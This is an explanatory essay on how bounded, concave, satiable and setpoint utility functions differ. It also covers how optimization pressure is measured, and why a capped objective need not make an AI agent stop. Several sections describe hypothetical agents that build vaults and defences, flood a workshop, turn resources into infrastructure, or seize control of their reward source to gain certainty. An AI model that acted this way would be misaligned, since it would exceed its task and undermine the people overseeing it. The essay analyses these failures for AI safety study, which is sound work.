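# Bounded utility, concave utility, satiation and setpoint regulation: telling them apart and finding what limits an agent

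## Utility, choice rules and optimization pressure

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome of a choice, with higher numbers for outcomes the chooser ranks higher. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to analyse decisions under uncertainty. AI researchers use them to describe, and sometimes to specify, what an artificial agent should bring about. Much of the concern about powerful AI agents is about objectives under which more is always better, because an agent with such an objective always has a reason to acquire whatever helps it produce more. One family of remedies builds a limit into the objective. Designers call the result "bounded", "satiable" or "homeostatic", and often expect the agent to do a moderate amount of work and then stop. Whether it stops depends on which property the objective really has and on parts of the agent outside the objective.

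### An agent with a bin of paperclips

Suppose an agent's task is to keep 100 paperclips in a bin. Its objective concerns the number of paperclips in the bin, written x. The utility function u assigns a number to each value of x, with u(100) = 10, u(80) = 6 and u(0) = 0. Each evening the agent must choose a plan for the night without being certain how any plan will turn out.

Decision theorists compare uncertain plans by their expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their possible outcomes. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) starts with a money example, a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. The bet's expected value is £3, half of 10 minus half of 4. Expected utility is calculated the same way, with utilities in place of pounds. If the bin stays on the desk, there is a 90% chance of 100 paperclips in the morning and a 10%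 chance that someone has taken 20. These outcomes have utilities of 10 and 6, so the expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6.

| Plan for the night | Possible results in the morning | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the bin on the desk | 100 paperclips (90%) or 80 (10%) | 9.6 |
| Carry the bin to a locked cupboard | 100 paperclips (98%) or none, after a spill (2%) | 9.8 |
| Build a guarded vault around the bin | 100 paperclips (99.99%) or none (0.01%) | 9.999 |

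An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that takes the option with the highest expected utility, here the vault. It need not contain a written utility function or do this arithmetic. Bales points out that we can predict a system's behaviour as long as the system acts as if it did.

The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter, as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how to measure these gaps, using a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Similarly, a utility of 6 for 80 paperclips means the agent is indifferent between 80 paperclips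 for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of a full bin and a 40% chance of an empty one.

If that 6 is raised to 9, the ranking of the three outcomes is unchanged, but the desk's expected utility becomes 9.9 and overtakes the cupboard's, which stays at 9.8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. Two sets of utilities rank "dry and unencumbered", "dry with an umbrella" and "wet" in the same order, but she should take the umbrella under one set and leave it at home under the other.

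Some changes to the numbers make no difference at all. Multiply every utility in the original example by 3 and add 5, and the plans score 33.8, 34.4 and 34.997, in the same order as before. This holds for any positive multiplier a and any constant b:

E[a·u + b] = a·E[u] + b

where E stands for the probability-weighted average. The probabilities within each plan add up to 1, so every plan gains the same b. The multiplier stretches all the gaps between plans by the same factor, and a positive factor cannot turn a lead into a deficit. A maximizer whose score runs from 0 to 1 therefore behaves exactly like one whose score for the same objective runs from 0 to a million, and a small maximum in a specification is no sign of restraint. The rule covers u as a whole, however. If u adds a score for paperclips to a penalty for electricity, then tripling the paperclip score alone changes the trade-off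 between them and may well change the plan.

Not every pattern of preferences fits a utility function of this kind. Bales lists four conditions that together guarantee a fit:

- completeness: the agent can compare any two prospects, if only by being indifferent between them
- transitivity: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C
- continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will risk C for a high enough chance of A, but will keep B if the risk of C is too great
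- independence: if it prefers A to B, mixing the same chance of some third prospect into both does not reverse the preference.

According to a well-known argument, advanced AI systems will meet these conditions because anyone could use a series of trades to lead a system that violated them to a guaranteed loss. Bales finds no such argument for continuity in the literature and concludes that the overall argument fails as it stands. Treating the bin agent as an expected-utility maximizer is therefore a modelling assumption, but a useful one, since most claims about "bounded" agents depend on it too.

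### From a ranking to an action

An agent that has calculated the expected utility of each plan still needs a choice rule to get from its ranking of options to an action. Decision theorists already separate some of the parts involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), counts the utility function and the probability function as distinct components of expected utility theory.

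A maximizer takes the option with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility is above a threshold. With a threshold of 9.5, the desk, the cupboard and the vault all pass, and the rule alone does not determine which one the agent will use.

A different rule is to choose at random from the better options. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called an agent that does this a quantilizer, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as a safer alternative to the maximizer. A quantilizer starts from a baseline, which is a set of ordinary plans, each with a probability, and draws from the top of it, say the best 1%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with a single rotten one. A random pick is very likely safe, but optimizing as hard as possible might mean selecting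 from only bad apples.

A maximizer, a satisficer and a quantilizer can have the same utility function u and still act differently, so u alone does not determine how an agent behaves.

### Four properties of the utility function

The terms that follow all describe the shape of u and leave the choice rule open.

- Bounded utility never goes above some ceiling or below some floor; some functions have only one of the two.
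- Concave utility is utility in which each further paperclip adds no more than the one before.
- Satiation means that utility reaches its highest value at a finite number of paperclips, so that more of them add nothing.
- A setpoint objective has its highest utility at a target value, and its utility falls on both sides of that value.

Writers on AI safety often use one of these words where another fits. In an influential blog post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) remarks that a satisficer whose threshold applies to utility itself is "simply a maximiser with a bounded utility function". He has in mind a function that stops rising at the threshold, which is satiation. A reader commented that "bounded" suggested to him a function that keeps rising towards a ceiling without reaching it, so that every extra paperclip still adds a little. Both functions are bounded, but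 further paperclips become worthless only when the function stops rising. Armstrong suggested calling an agent with that kind of function a "maximiser with cutoff", and the reader agreed.

Armstrong himself was writing about a different agent, whose threshold applies to expected utility. If its utility equals the number of paperclips and its target is 9, it can stop once it is 90% sure of having built ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. Its utility function has no upper bound. The limit is in its choice rule, and Armstrong argued that this limit is fragile because the agent may turn itself into a maximizer. "Satisficer" therefore refers, within a single paragraph, to both a property of u and a property of the choice rule.

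Discussions of homeostatic goals also mix boundedness with setpoint regulation. A homeostatic goal is modelled on the way a body keeps its temperature near a target. Advocates of such goals for AI have argued that they are safer because they are bounded, with an optimal zone in place of endless improvement. This is a setpoint objective, in which the agent usually loses utility in proportion to the square of the gap between the quantity and its target. Utility is highest at the target but has no lower bound, so it falls without limit as the bin overflows. Neither the upper bound nor the lack of a lower one determines how the agent will act once the bin appears to hold 100 paperclips.

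### Optimization pressure and how to measure it

Two agents with the same objective can differ greatly in how strongly they pursue it. Optimization pressure is the degree to which an agent's choice is pushed towards options that would be rare under an ordinary baseline of behaviour, and it is usually measured in bits. The blog post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* sets out a definition by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the number of bits is how many times one must halve 1 to reach the baseline probability of doing at least as well as the agent did. If eight outcomes are equally likely under the baseline and the agent gets the second best, that probability is 2 in 8, or a quarter, which makes 2 bits. Choosing from the best 1 in 100 of baseline options comes to about 6.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 100), and choosing from the best one in a million comes to about 20.

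Measured optimization pressure depends on whether one counts outcomes or plans. Suppose that the bin holds 100 paperclips on half of all ordinary mornings. An agent that makes sure of the 100 has produced an outcome with a baseline probability of one half, which is one bit, whether it shut a window or built a vault. Counted over plans, building the vault takes many more bits than shutting the window, because people shut windows every day and almost nobody builds a vault to protect paperclips. Plans are the better thing to count when judging an agent's conduct.

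Yudkowsky's measure uses only the ranking of options, so rescaling u doesn't change it. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* treats this property as close to a requirement, and calls any measure that changes when someone rescales the utilities "very questionable". But the measure therefore ignores the sizes of the gaps between utilities. The second-best outcome gets the same number of bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst. To fix this, the post tries comparing utilities with the worst outcome. This fails because adding an imaginary, terrible outcome with zero probability can make the measure arbitrarily low.

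Choosing the baseline is a harder problem. One commenter on the post notes that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and says that finding the right default distribution is essentially the whole problem. The bin agent has the same difficulty. The vault is extraordinarily rare under a baseline drawn from the habits of office clerks but not under one drawn from the habits of bank-security contractors, so a figure in bits means little without a stated baseline.

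For a language model, a natural baseline is the model before the optimization in question. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) measures how far a system has moved from this baseline by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities, averaged over the new system's outputs. Drawing at random from the best 1% of outputs makes each of them 100 times as probable as before, so the divergence is again 6.6 bits.

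A common method called best-of-n generates n answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest score. Its divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms, a bound that *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) credits to Beirami and colleagues and to Mroueh. For 100 answers, the bound is about 3.6 natural units, or 5.2 bits. Best-of-100 applies less optimization pressure than a draw from the best 1% because in about 37% of runs none of the 100 answers falls in the best 1%.

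Optimization pressure matters because objectives are usually imperfect proxies for what their designers care about. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to fail once someone selects hard for it. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four forms of that failure, which start to appear at roughly successive levels of optimization power. However, the number of bits does not directly measure danger. Wahi notes that a small shift can concentrate probability on a flaw close to the baseline, while a large shift may lead to places where the score is accurate. For example, the draw from the best 1% can make any one plan at most 100 times as likely. A disastrous plan with a baseline probability of one in a million therefore stays at or below one in 10,000, but one with a baseline probability of one in 200 can rise to one in two.

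### Four meanings of "limited"

When someone calls an agent limited, the limit may apply to any of four things.

| What the limit applies to | The bin agent with this limit | The bin agent without it |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the quantity it seeks | Aims for 100 paperclips and no more | Goes on adding paperclips |
| Which gambles it accepts | Will not stake a full bin on a small chance of a million paperclips | Takes the bet whenever the average number of paperclips is higher |
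| How much certainty it seeks | Leaves the bin alone once it is 98% sure of the count | Keeps counting and guarding for further fractions of a percent |
| How many resources it uses | Spends a few minutes and a little electricity | Builds the vault, whatever the vault costs |

An agent can be limited in one of these and excessive in the others. Even if a 101st paperclip adds nothing to u, the maximizer from the first table still builds the vault. Conversely, an agent with a fixed ration of electricity may use all of it to make paperclips and never regard any number as enough. Caution about gambles can even make an agent seek certainty more strongly, because the more weight it gives to an empty bin, the more it gains by removing the last small chance of one.

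Unlike these limits, low optimization pressure ties the agent to the baseline, so it restrains the agent only as far as the baseline is itself restrained. If the clerks who supplied the baseline count the paperclips once and stop, an agent held close to their habits will mostly do the same, but it will also order stationery by the truckload if that is what the clerks usually do.

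## How to tell the four properties apart in a written objective

Anyone with a formula for u can check each property with a short test. The tests below are for a quantity x that starts at zero, such as the number of paperclips in the bin. Each test has to hold for every possible amount, including amounts the agent may never reach.

- ceiling: there is a number M such that u(x) ≤ M for every x
- floor: there is a number m such that u(x) ≥ m for every x
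- concavity: for any two amounts x and y and any weight t between 0 and 1, u(tx + (1 − t)y) ≥ t·u(x) + (1 − t)·u(y)
- satiation: there is a finite amount k such that u(k) ≥ u(x) for every x
- setpoint: there is an amount s above zero such that u(s) > u(x) for every other x, and u never falls on the way up to s and never rises beyond it.

The inequality for concavity means that the graph of u never dips below a straight line between two of its points. The bin agent's original utilities were 0 for an empty bin, 6 for 80 paperclips and 10 for 100. They fail this test because the line from the empty bin to the full one passes through 8 at 80 paperclips, which is above the actual utility of 6. The first 80 paperclips add an average of 0.075 each, and the last 20 add an average of 0.2. If 80 paperclips had a utility of 9, the three values would be consistent with concavity, but three values are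 not enough to prove it. They also don't show whether the agent satiates, because that depends on what u does above 100.

If the function is smooth, one can use its derivatives. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) uses bread to illustrate four standard conditions from economics, the Inada conditions. More bread always gives more utility (the first derivative is positive), but each new piece adds less than the last (the second derivative is negative). The utility added by another piece approaches zero as the amount of bread grows without limit, and it grows without limit as the amount of bread approaches zero.

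Diminishing marginal utility doesn't imply an upper bound, though the two are easy to confuse. The square root of x meets all four conditions, yet it exceeds any number M once x is larger than M². Each additional unit adds less, but the additions don't shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite.

### Eight functions compared

In this table a, c and s are positive constants.

| u(x) for x ≥ 0 | Ceiling | Floor | Concave | Satiation | Setpoint |
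|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | none | 0 | yes, but not strictly | no | no |
| ln(1 + x) | none | 0 | strictly | no | no |
| 1 − e^(−ax) | 1, never reached | 0 | strictly | no | no |
| x²/(1 + x²) | 1, never reached | 0 | no | no | no |
| min(x, c) | c | 0 | yes, but not strictly | from c | no |
| 1 if x ≥ c, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | no | from c | no |
| −(x − s)² | 0 | none | strictly | at s | at s |
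| −min((x − s)², 1) | 0 | −1 | no | at s | at s |

The straight line in the first row is concave under the inequality above, because each paperclip adds no more than the one before, but it is not strictly concave. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* instead describes concave functions as bending down, convex functions as bending up, and linear functions as doing neither.

Units matter for some of the other entries. The function x²/(1 + x²) is not concave, because its slope rises until x is about 0.58. If x counts single paperclips, this doesn't show, because each paperclip adds less than the one before (the first three add 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1). If x counts hundreds of paperclips, each paperclip up to about the 58th adds more than the one before. Similarly, if x counts single paperclips and the target s is 100, −min((x − s)², 1) is 0 at exactly 100 and −1 at every other whole number, so 99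 paperclips are as bad as none. With x in hundreds and a target of 1, the value falls gradually on both sides of the target and reaches −1 only at 0 and 200 paperclips.

Whether a utility function is bounded also depends on the range of x. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) train language models to be cautious about gambles with money and other resources, using the function −e^(−αx) with α = 0.01 per dollar. This is 1 − e^(−αx) minus 1, so it represents the same preferences. For x ≥ 0, it never falls below −1. But x is negative when the agent loses money, and over negative values the function has no lower bound. Dhoot and colleagues put the utility of losing $500 at about −148 and the utility of gaining $100 at about −0.37.

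A limit on x can also create properties that the formula lacks. If the bin holds at most 500 paperclips, then even u = x has a ceiling and satiates at 500. That limit comes from the bin, and it goes away if the agent can get a bigger one. The test should therefore cover every amount the agent could bring about, not just the amounts its present equipment allows.

### What follows from what

A setpoint implies satiation. If u(s) is higher than u(x) for every other x, then utility reaches its maximum at the finite amount s.

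Satiation implies a ceiling, because u never exceeds its highest value, u(k). A setpoint objective therefore has a ceiling too.

Suppose u is strictly concave everywhere and satiates at some amount k above zero. Then k is a setpoint. If another amount had the same utility as k, the amount halfway between them would have a higher utility, but k already has the highest. The maximum is therefore unique, and strict concavity makes u rise all the way up to k and fall beyond it. So an objective under which each further paperclip always adds less than the one before cannot reach a maximum and then stay flat.

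A concave setpoint objective has no lower bound. Once a further paperclip lowers utility by some amount d, concavity requires every later paperclip to lower it by at least d, so the losses add up without limit. A designer who wants both a setpoint and a worst possible score needs a non-concave objective, such as −min((x − s)², 1).

The other inferences people tend to make from one property to another are invalid, and the table has a counterexample to each.

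**A ceiling without satiation.** The function 1 − e^(−ax) keeps rising towards 1 but never reaches it. The written character description, or "constitution", that Dhoot and colleagues use in training mixes this kind of ceiling with satiation. One of its statements begins "I am content with enough", which describes satiation. Another gives the formula −e^(−αx), under which more money always adds utility, although at α = 0.01 all the money in the world beyond the first $1,000 adds only about 0.00005. In their risk-neutral constitution, the model denies becoming satiated and explains that each additional unit has the same value as the last. A constant value per unit does rule out satiation, but so does their risk-averse formula, because each additional unit still adds some value.

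A bounded utility function that never satiates as written can satiate when a computer evaluates it. Double-precision arithmetic rounds 1 − e^(−0.01x) to exactly 1 once x passes about 3,743. The function −e^(−0.01x) represents the same preferences, but its computed value keeps rising until x is about 74,000.

A utility function can have a ceiling without being concave. One example is the function that equals 0 below c paperclips and 1 at c or more. It never exceeds 1, but it isn't concave, because under a concave function each extra paperclip adds no more than the one before. With c = 100, the 100th paperclip adds 1 after the 99th added nothing.

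The function ln(1 + x) is concave and grows slowly, but it has no upper limit. It reaches 10 at about 22,000 paperclips and 20 at about 485 million.

The function min(x, c), where x is the number of paperclips, has satiation but no setpoint. It is flat above c, so surplus paperclips don't lower utility, whereas a setpoint objective penalizes them. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) models an agent with bodily needs that gets a negative reward if it keeps consuming a resource after passing its setpoint. The further past the setpoint it already was, the more negative the reward.

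Some writers use "satiated" more loosely. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving an AI system an outcome that it values about as highly as a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it wants most, with some neutral outcome otherwise. A system with utility 1 − e^(−0.01x), where x is in dollars, would reach that point at about $461, however large the best offer was. But the comparison covers only cheap outcomes, so a system whose utility is x can reach it too. If the largest cheap payment is $1,000, $990 is enough. Whether a system is "satiated" in this sense depends on the list of offers as well as the system, and the same system may want far more once someone adds a larger offer.

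The properties also differ in how they can be observed. Satiation and setpoints depend only on how the agent ranks amounts, whereas ceilings and concavity depend on the gaps between utilities. The functions x and x/(1 + x) rank amounts in the same order, but only x/(1 + x) has a ceiling. Someone who watches an agent choose between fixed numbers of paperclips may learn that it stops wanting more at 100. They would have to watch it choose between gambles to learn whether its utility has a ceiling that it never reaches.

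### Limits per step, per day and per bin

A bounded reward at each step does not guarantee a bounded total score. Many agents are trained to maximize the sum of the rewards they collect at each step of a task. If the reward is never more than 1 per step, the sum can still reach T over T steps. An agent that earns 1 point for each hour a bin is fully stocked can earn 24 points in a day and 8,760 in a year. Its total has no ceiling unless something fixes the number of hours.

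Designers often discount later rewards, which means multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The largest possible total is then

S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Multiplying S by γ gives the same series without its first term, so γS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1 − γ). Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trains simulated agents in small grid worlds with γ = 0.99, a common choice. At that value, discounted rewards of at most 1 per step add up to at most 100.

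An agent that earns 1 at every step has a discounted total of about 39.5 after 50 steps, 63.4 after 100 and 99.3 after 500. After T steps the total is 100 × (1 − 0.99^T), which is the function 1 − e^(−ax) again, multiplied by 100 and with time as x. The total has a ceiling but no satiation, so the agent always gains something by lasting longer.

*We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs* gives an example of such an objective. An AI system would value the time that a tungsten cube spends on a particular desk, discounted by a factor of e^(−0.231t) after t years. At any moment, all that counts is whether the cube is on the desk. The lifetime total is at most 1/0.231, or about 4.3. Half of that maximum comes from the first three years and about 90% from the first ten, but the cube's presence always adds some value.

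Whether an agent gains by lasting longer also depends on where the reward's zero point is. Suppose the reward at each step is −min((x − s)², 1), which runs from −1 to 0, and a stopped agent receives 0 from then on. Lasting longer can never raise the total, and an agent that expects to miss its target would do better to end the run. If we add 1 to the reward at every step, it runs from 0 to 1. This doesn't affect the agent's choices when the number of steps is fixed. But if the agent can affect the number of steps, each extra step with the bin on target now adds a point to its total. Adding a constant to u is therefore guaranteed to leave the agent's choices unchanged only when u scores the whole outcome.

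Rewards for events raise the same problem. One of Metoyer's comparison rewards pays a fixed amount each time the agent picks up an object or opens a door, repeats included. The payment per event is limited, yet Metoyer notes that the agent can farm the reward "without bound" by repeating the event. In a second version each kind of event pays only once per episode, which limits the total. (The homeostatic reward that Metoyer mainly studies pays for reductions in a need, and has a cap of 0.75 per episode.)

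Needs that recur are limited per day but not over a lifetime. Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, calls such objectives "rate-limited" and gives the example of the human need for novelty, since a person may have had enough for today and will want more tomorrow. *Utility theory front to back* (2011) similarly uses a utility function that is strictly concave and increasing up to a satiation level of consumption, which may differ from moment to moment. If colleagues take 5 paperclips from a bin every day, an agent that wants exactly 100 in it will supply 1,825 a year for as long as it runs, so the total it uses has no upper limit even though the bin never holds more than 100.

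A cap can likewise apply to each bin separately. If the agent scores min(x, 100) for every bin and adds up the scores, then n full bins score 100n, and the agent can raise its score by acquiring and filling more bins. Capping the total number of paperclips instead removes that gain. The order also matters for setpoints. Under a squared penalty, a shortage of 100 paperclips in a single bin gives a penalty of 100², or 10,000, while the same shortage spread over 100 bins, one paperclip each, gives a total penalty of only 100. Pihlakas warns of this error, in which a large discrepancy for a group is missed because it is split into many small individual ones.

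The "bin" may be the agent itself. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes giving AI systems the utility function 1 − e^(−αw) and paying them small wages to cooperate. It also discusses whether the function applies to each running copy of a model or to all copies together. If copies care as much about one another's pay as about their own, paying a single copy about 10 cents a day is enough for all. If each cares only about its own pay, every copy needs that amount. Redwood Research's proposal similarly assumes that each task satisfies the system's preferences separately. A preference for having its weights stored permanently would not fit that assumption, because the developers either store them or they don't.

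In Forethought's formula, w is the agent's net worth plus the discounted value of all its future payments, so the ceiling applies to its total wealth. Applying the formula to each day's pay and adding up the results would give a very different total. At α = 0.01, a payment of $100 has a utility of 0.63, so ten such payments on ten days would add up to 6.3. Counted together as $1,000 of wealth, the same payments have a utility of just under 1.

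Finally, concavity in one quantity need not carry over to another. Forethought's opening example assumes that an AI system values paperclips linearly and that resources convert linearly into paperclips, so the system values resources linearly too. But suppose that, with economies of scale, twice the money makes four times the paperclips, so that an amount of money w makes x = w² paperclips in suitable units. Then a utility of √x is strictly concave in paperclips but linear in money. A ceiling does carry over, because if utility never exceeds M for any number of paperclips, it never exceeds M for any amount of money spent on them.

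### Three specifications for the bin agent

**"Make 100 paperclips."** At least three functions fit these words, and they differ at amounts the sentence does not mention.

| Function | 50 paperclips | 99 | 100 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if x ≥ 100, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| min(x, 100) | 50 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| −(x − 100)² | −2,500 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

All three satiate and therefore have a ceiling. To choose between them, you have to know what 50 paperclips are worth and whether a 101st does harm. Pihlakas uses this task as an example and expects a homeostatic agent to rest once it has about 100. The squared penalty in the same post makes it a setpoint objective, under which 102 paperclips are exactly as bad as 98. The verb also matters, because "make" refers to paperclips produced, so an agent that has made 100 has finished even if someone empties the bin. The bin agent's task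 is to keep 100 there, which makes x the number in the bin but leaves open how long the agent must keep them there.

**"Score the bin from 0 to 1 every hour by how close it is to 100, and maximize the sum."** The hourly score has a setpoint at 100, a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. If the bin is kept at 100, the sum grows linearly with the number of hours and has no ceiling or satiation. Only the hourly score is bounded. If the objective counts only the first 24 hours, the sum has a ceiling of 24 and also satiates in time, since later hours add nothing.

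**"Be content with enough paperclips, and let each extra one matter less than the last."** Taken literally for every paperclip, the second half means strict concavity. Combined with "enough", that forces a setpoint, because if the 100th paperclip is the last to add anything, adding more must eventually do harm. The intended meaning is more likely that paperclips matter less and less up to 100 and not at all beyond. The function 1 − (1 − x/100)² up to 100 paperclips, and 1 from there on, does this. It gives 0.75 for 50 paperclips, 0.99 for 90 and 1 for 100 or more, so it is concave and satiates without a setpoint. Without "content with enough", ln(1 + x) would also fit the sentence, and the objective might have no ceiling.

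## Why a maximizer with bounded utility is still a maximizer

An expected-utility maximizer compares its options with one another, not with the upper bound on its utility. Even when it is already close to that bound, it keeps going as long as a slightly better option is available.

### Paperclips in a finite universe

An agent that values every paperclip equally has utility u = x, where x is the number of paperclips. If the universe has only enough matter for N paperclips, the agent's utility never exceeds N. Dividing by N gives x/N, which runs from 0 to 1. This doesn't change the agent's choices, because multiplying utility by a positive constant never does. With either function, the agent prefers a 50% chance of three million paperclips, and otherwise none, to a million for certain.

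If N is 10^50, the gamble's expected utility after the division is higher by only 5 × 10^−45, but a maximizer picks the higher option however small the difference. The paperclip maximizer, the standard example of an agent that never has enough, already has bounded utility in any finite universe, because its utility can't rise further once there is nothing left to turn into paperclips.

Some versions of expected utility theory even require a bound. *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) states a theorem that any utility function meeting the theory's conditions has both a ceiling and a floor. If utility had no ceiling, a gamble could offer prizes with utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on, at probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. The agent would then give up any ordinary prize for the smallest chance of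 playing, which violates the continuity condition.

The theorem assumes that gambles can have infinitely many possible outcomes. Bales considers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, and in that case a maximizer's utility can be unbounded. In either case, a bound on an agent's utility does not indicate that the agent does something other than maximize.

### A ceiling that utility never reaches

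An agent whose utility from x paperclips is 1 − e^(−0.01x) can approach a utility of 1 but never reach it. When it has 1,000 paperclips, the next one adds roughly 4.5 × 10^−7 to its utility. At 2,000, the next one adds about 2 × 10^−11. These gains are tiny but positive, so the agent makes another paperclip whenever it can do so without giving anything up.

When the agent knows exactly how many paperclips each option will produce, it makes the same choices as an agent with u = x, because both functions always rank more paperclips above fewer. If either agent had a machine that turned scrap into paperclips with no drawbacks, it would have no reason to switch the machine off. Even a very small fixed loss of utility per paperclip would eventually outweigh the bounded agent's shrinking gains, but the bound does not create that loss.

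### Doubt about success

Satiation goes further than a ceiling, since it makes extra units worthless. Suppose an AI system has the task of painting one car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. If a plan succeeds with probability p, its expected utility is

E[u] = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Maximizing expected utility here means maximizing the probability that at least one car is pink. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of success beats a plan with a 0.999 chance, and a plan with a 0.99999 chance beats both. The agent may add a second coat of paint or post a guard at the garage. It may also paint every other car it can reach, because each one makes success a little more likely.

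Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, applies the same reasoning to Disney's sorcerer's apprentice. Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and the broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm. Although the task involves only one cauldron and a short period, and the highest utility seems easy to reach, the broomstick's confidence that the cauldron is full stays below 1 because its cameras or memory might be faulty. This follows Cromwell's rule, a principle against giving factual claims a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Each extra bucket of water raises the probability slightly, so the broomstick keeps adding water until the workshop floods.

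*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarizes his example of an agent that wants only to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it always values becoming more certain that there are ten more than it values stopping. Bostrom calls the result "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI system turns most of the available resources into infrastructure for its goal.

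Recounting the paperclips raises the probability of success only because the agent can correct a shortage it finds. Suppose the bin agent has utility 1 for at least 100 paperclips and 0 for fewer, and there is a 1% chance the bin is short. Each count detects a shortage 99% of the time, the counts err independently, and the agent tops up the bin whenever a count is low. A false alarm does no harm, because surplus paperclips don't lower utility.

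| Number of counts | Chance that the bin is still short | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9999 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 0.999999 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 million | 0.99999999 |

Each count is worth a hundredth of the one before, but always more than zero. In practice the errors would not stay independent. If the camera is stuck on an old picture, every count that relies on it fails in the same way. The agent then gains more from a second camera than from another count, and after that perhaps from a separate power supply for each camera. So even a task as small as checking a bin can give a maximizer a reason to build equipment.

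The agent may also doubt whether its success will last. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical superintelligence that cares only about painting one particular car red. It could still spend extra energy making sure that the car was red, and build defences to stop anyone from ever repainting it blue. A deadline would remove the reason to defend the car afterwards. But the broomstick also had a deadline, 1 pm, and a maximizer could still use a great deal of water before then.

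Capping an agent's reward does not remove its incentive to interfere with how the reward arrives. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that has to work out from its rewards what its trainers want. It may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. The agent then has an incentive to take control of the source of its reward. This incentive remains if the highest possible reward is 1, because receiving 1 for certain is still better than receiving it with probability 0.999.

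### Certain success

Now suppose that nothing the agent can do changes the probability of success. All its options then have the same expected utility, and it is indifferent between them, even if it isn't certain of success. After 1 pm, for example, nothing the broomstick does can affect whether the cauldron was full at 1 pm. Its options all have an expected utility of 1 if it is certain that the cauldron was full, and 0.97 if it is 97% sure.

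An agent that is indifferent between a modest plan and an excessive one has no reason to prefer the excessive one, but it may still choose it. If doing nothing and building a vault have the same score, the choice depends on how the program breaks ties, for example by taking whichever option comes first in a list. Arbital points out that a broomstick that accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95 could go on to destroy the world after 1 pm, because nothing in its instructions rules this out. The same is true of an indifferent maximizer.

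Any other term in the utility function can break the tie, however small its weight. Suppose that

u = min(x, 100)/100 + 0.000000001 × y

where y is the number of rubber bands the agent owns. Once the bin is certain to hold 100 paperclips whatever the agent does, its options differ only in y, and the agent collects rubber bands as single-mindedly as if it had never cared about anything else. If y is the amount of electricity saved instead, the agent switches everything off. So the behaviour of a satiated agent depends on the parts of its objective that its designers may have thought too small to matter.

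One reason Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic is that the sum of a satiable preference and an insatiable one is insatiable. People stop thinking about oxygen when they have enough, but they want other things without limit, such as a better world. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI system with many complex preferences will want all the remaining resources if even one of those preferences never satiates, or if there is one goal it is never sure of having reached.

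Redwood Research also uses a bodily need as its analogy but draws a more hopeful conclusion. Hunger isn't an "aligned" motive, but it takes little to satisfy, and a well-fed person can be entirely good. An AI system can also have unintended preferences that take little to satisfy. These are dangerous because getting round its developers may be the best way to fulfil them. If the developers fulfil those preferences themselves, the system loses that particular motive for getting round them.

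These two positions are compatible. Satisfying a preference removes the agent's reasons to misbehave for the sake of that preference, but the agent still acts on its other preferences. Redwood Research's proposal therefore helps most with a system whose troublesome preferences all take few resources to satisfy, and it gives little protection against a preference that takes many resources to satisfy and that the developers missed.

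### What the argument from doubt assumes

The argument that a satiated agent still goes to extremes has three premises:

- effort is free, so nothing in the objective counts against using more time, electricity or anything else
- some available action always raises the probability of success, if only slightly
- the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, and its utility depends only on whether the task succeeds.

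If effort has a cost, an improvement of one in a million justifies only a limited amount of it.

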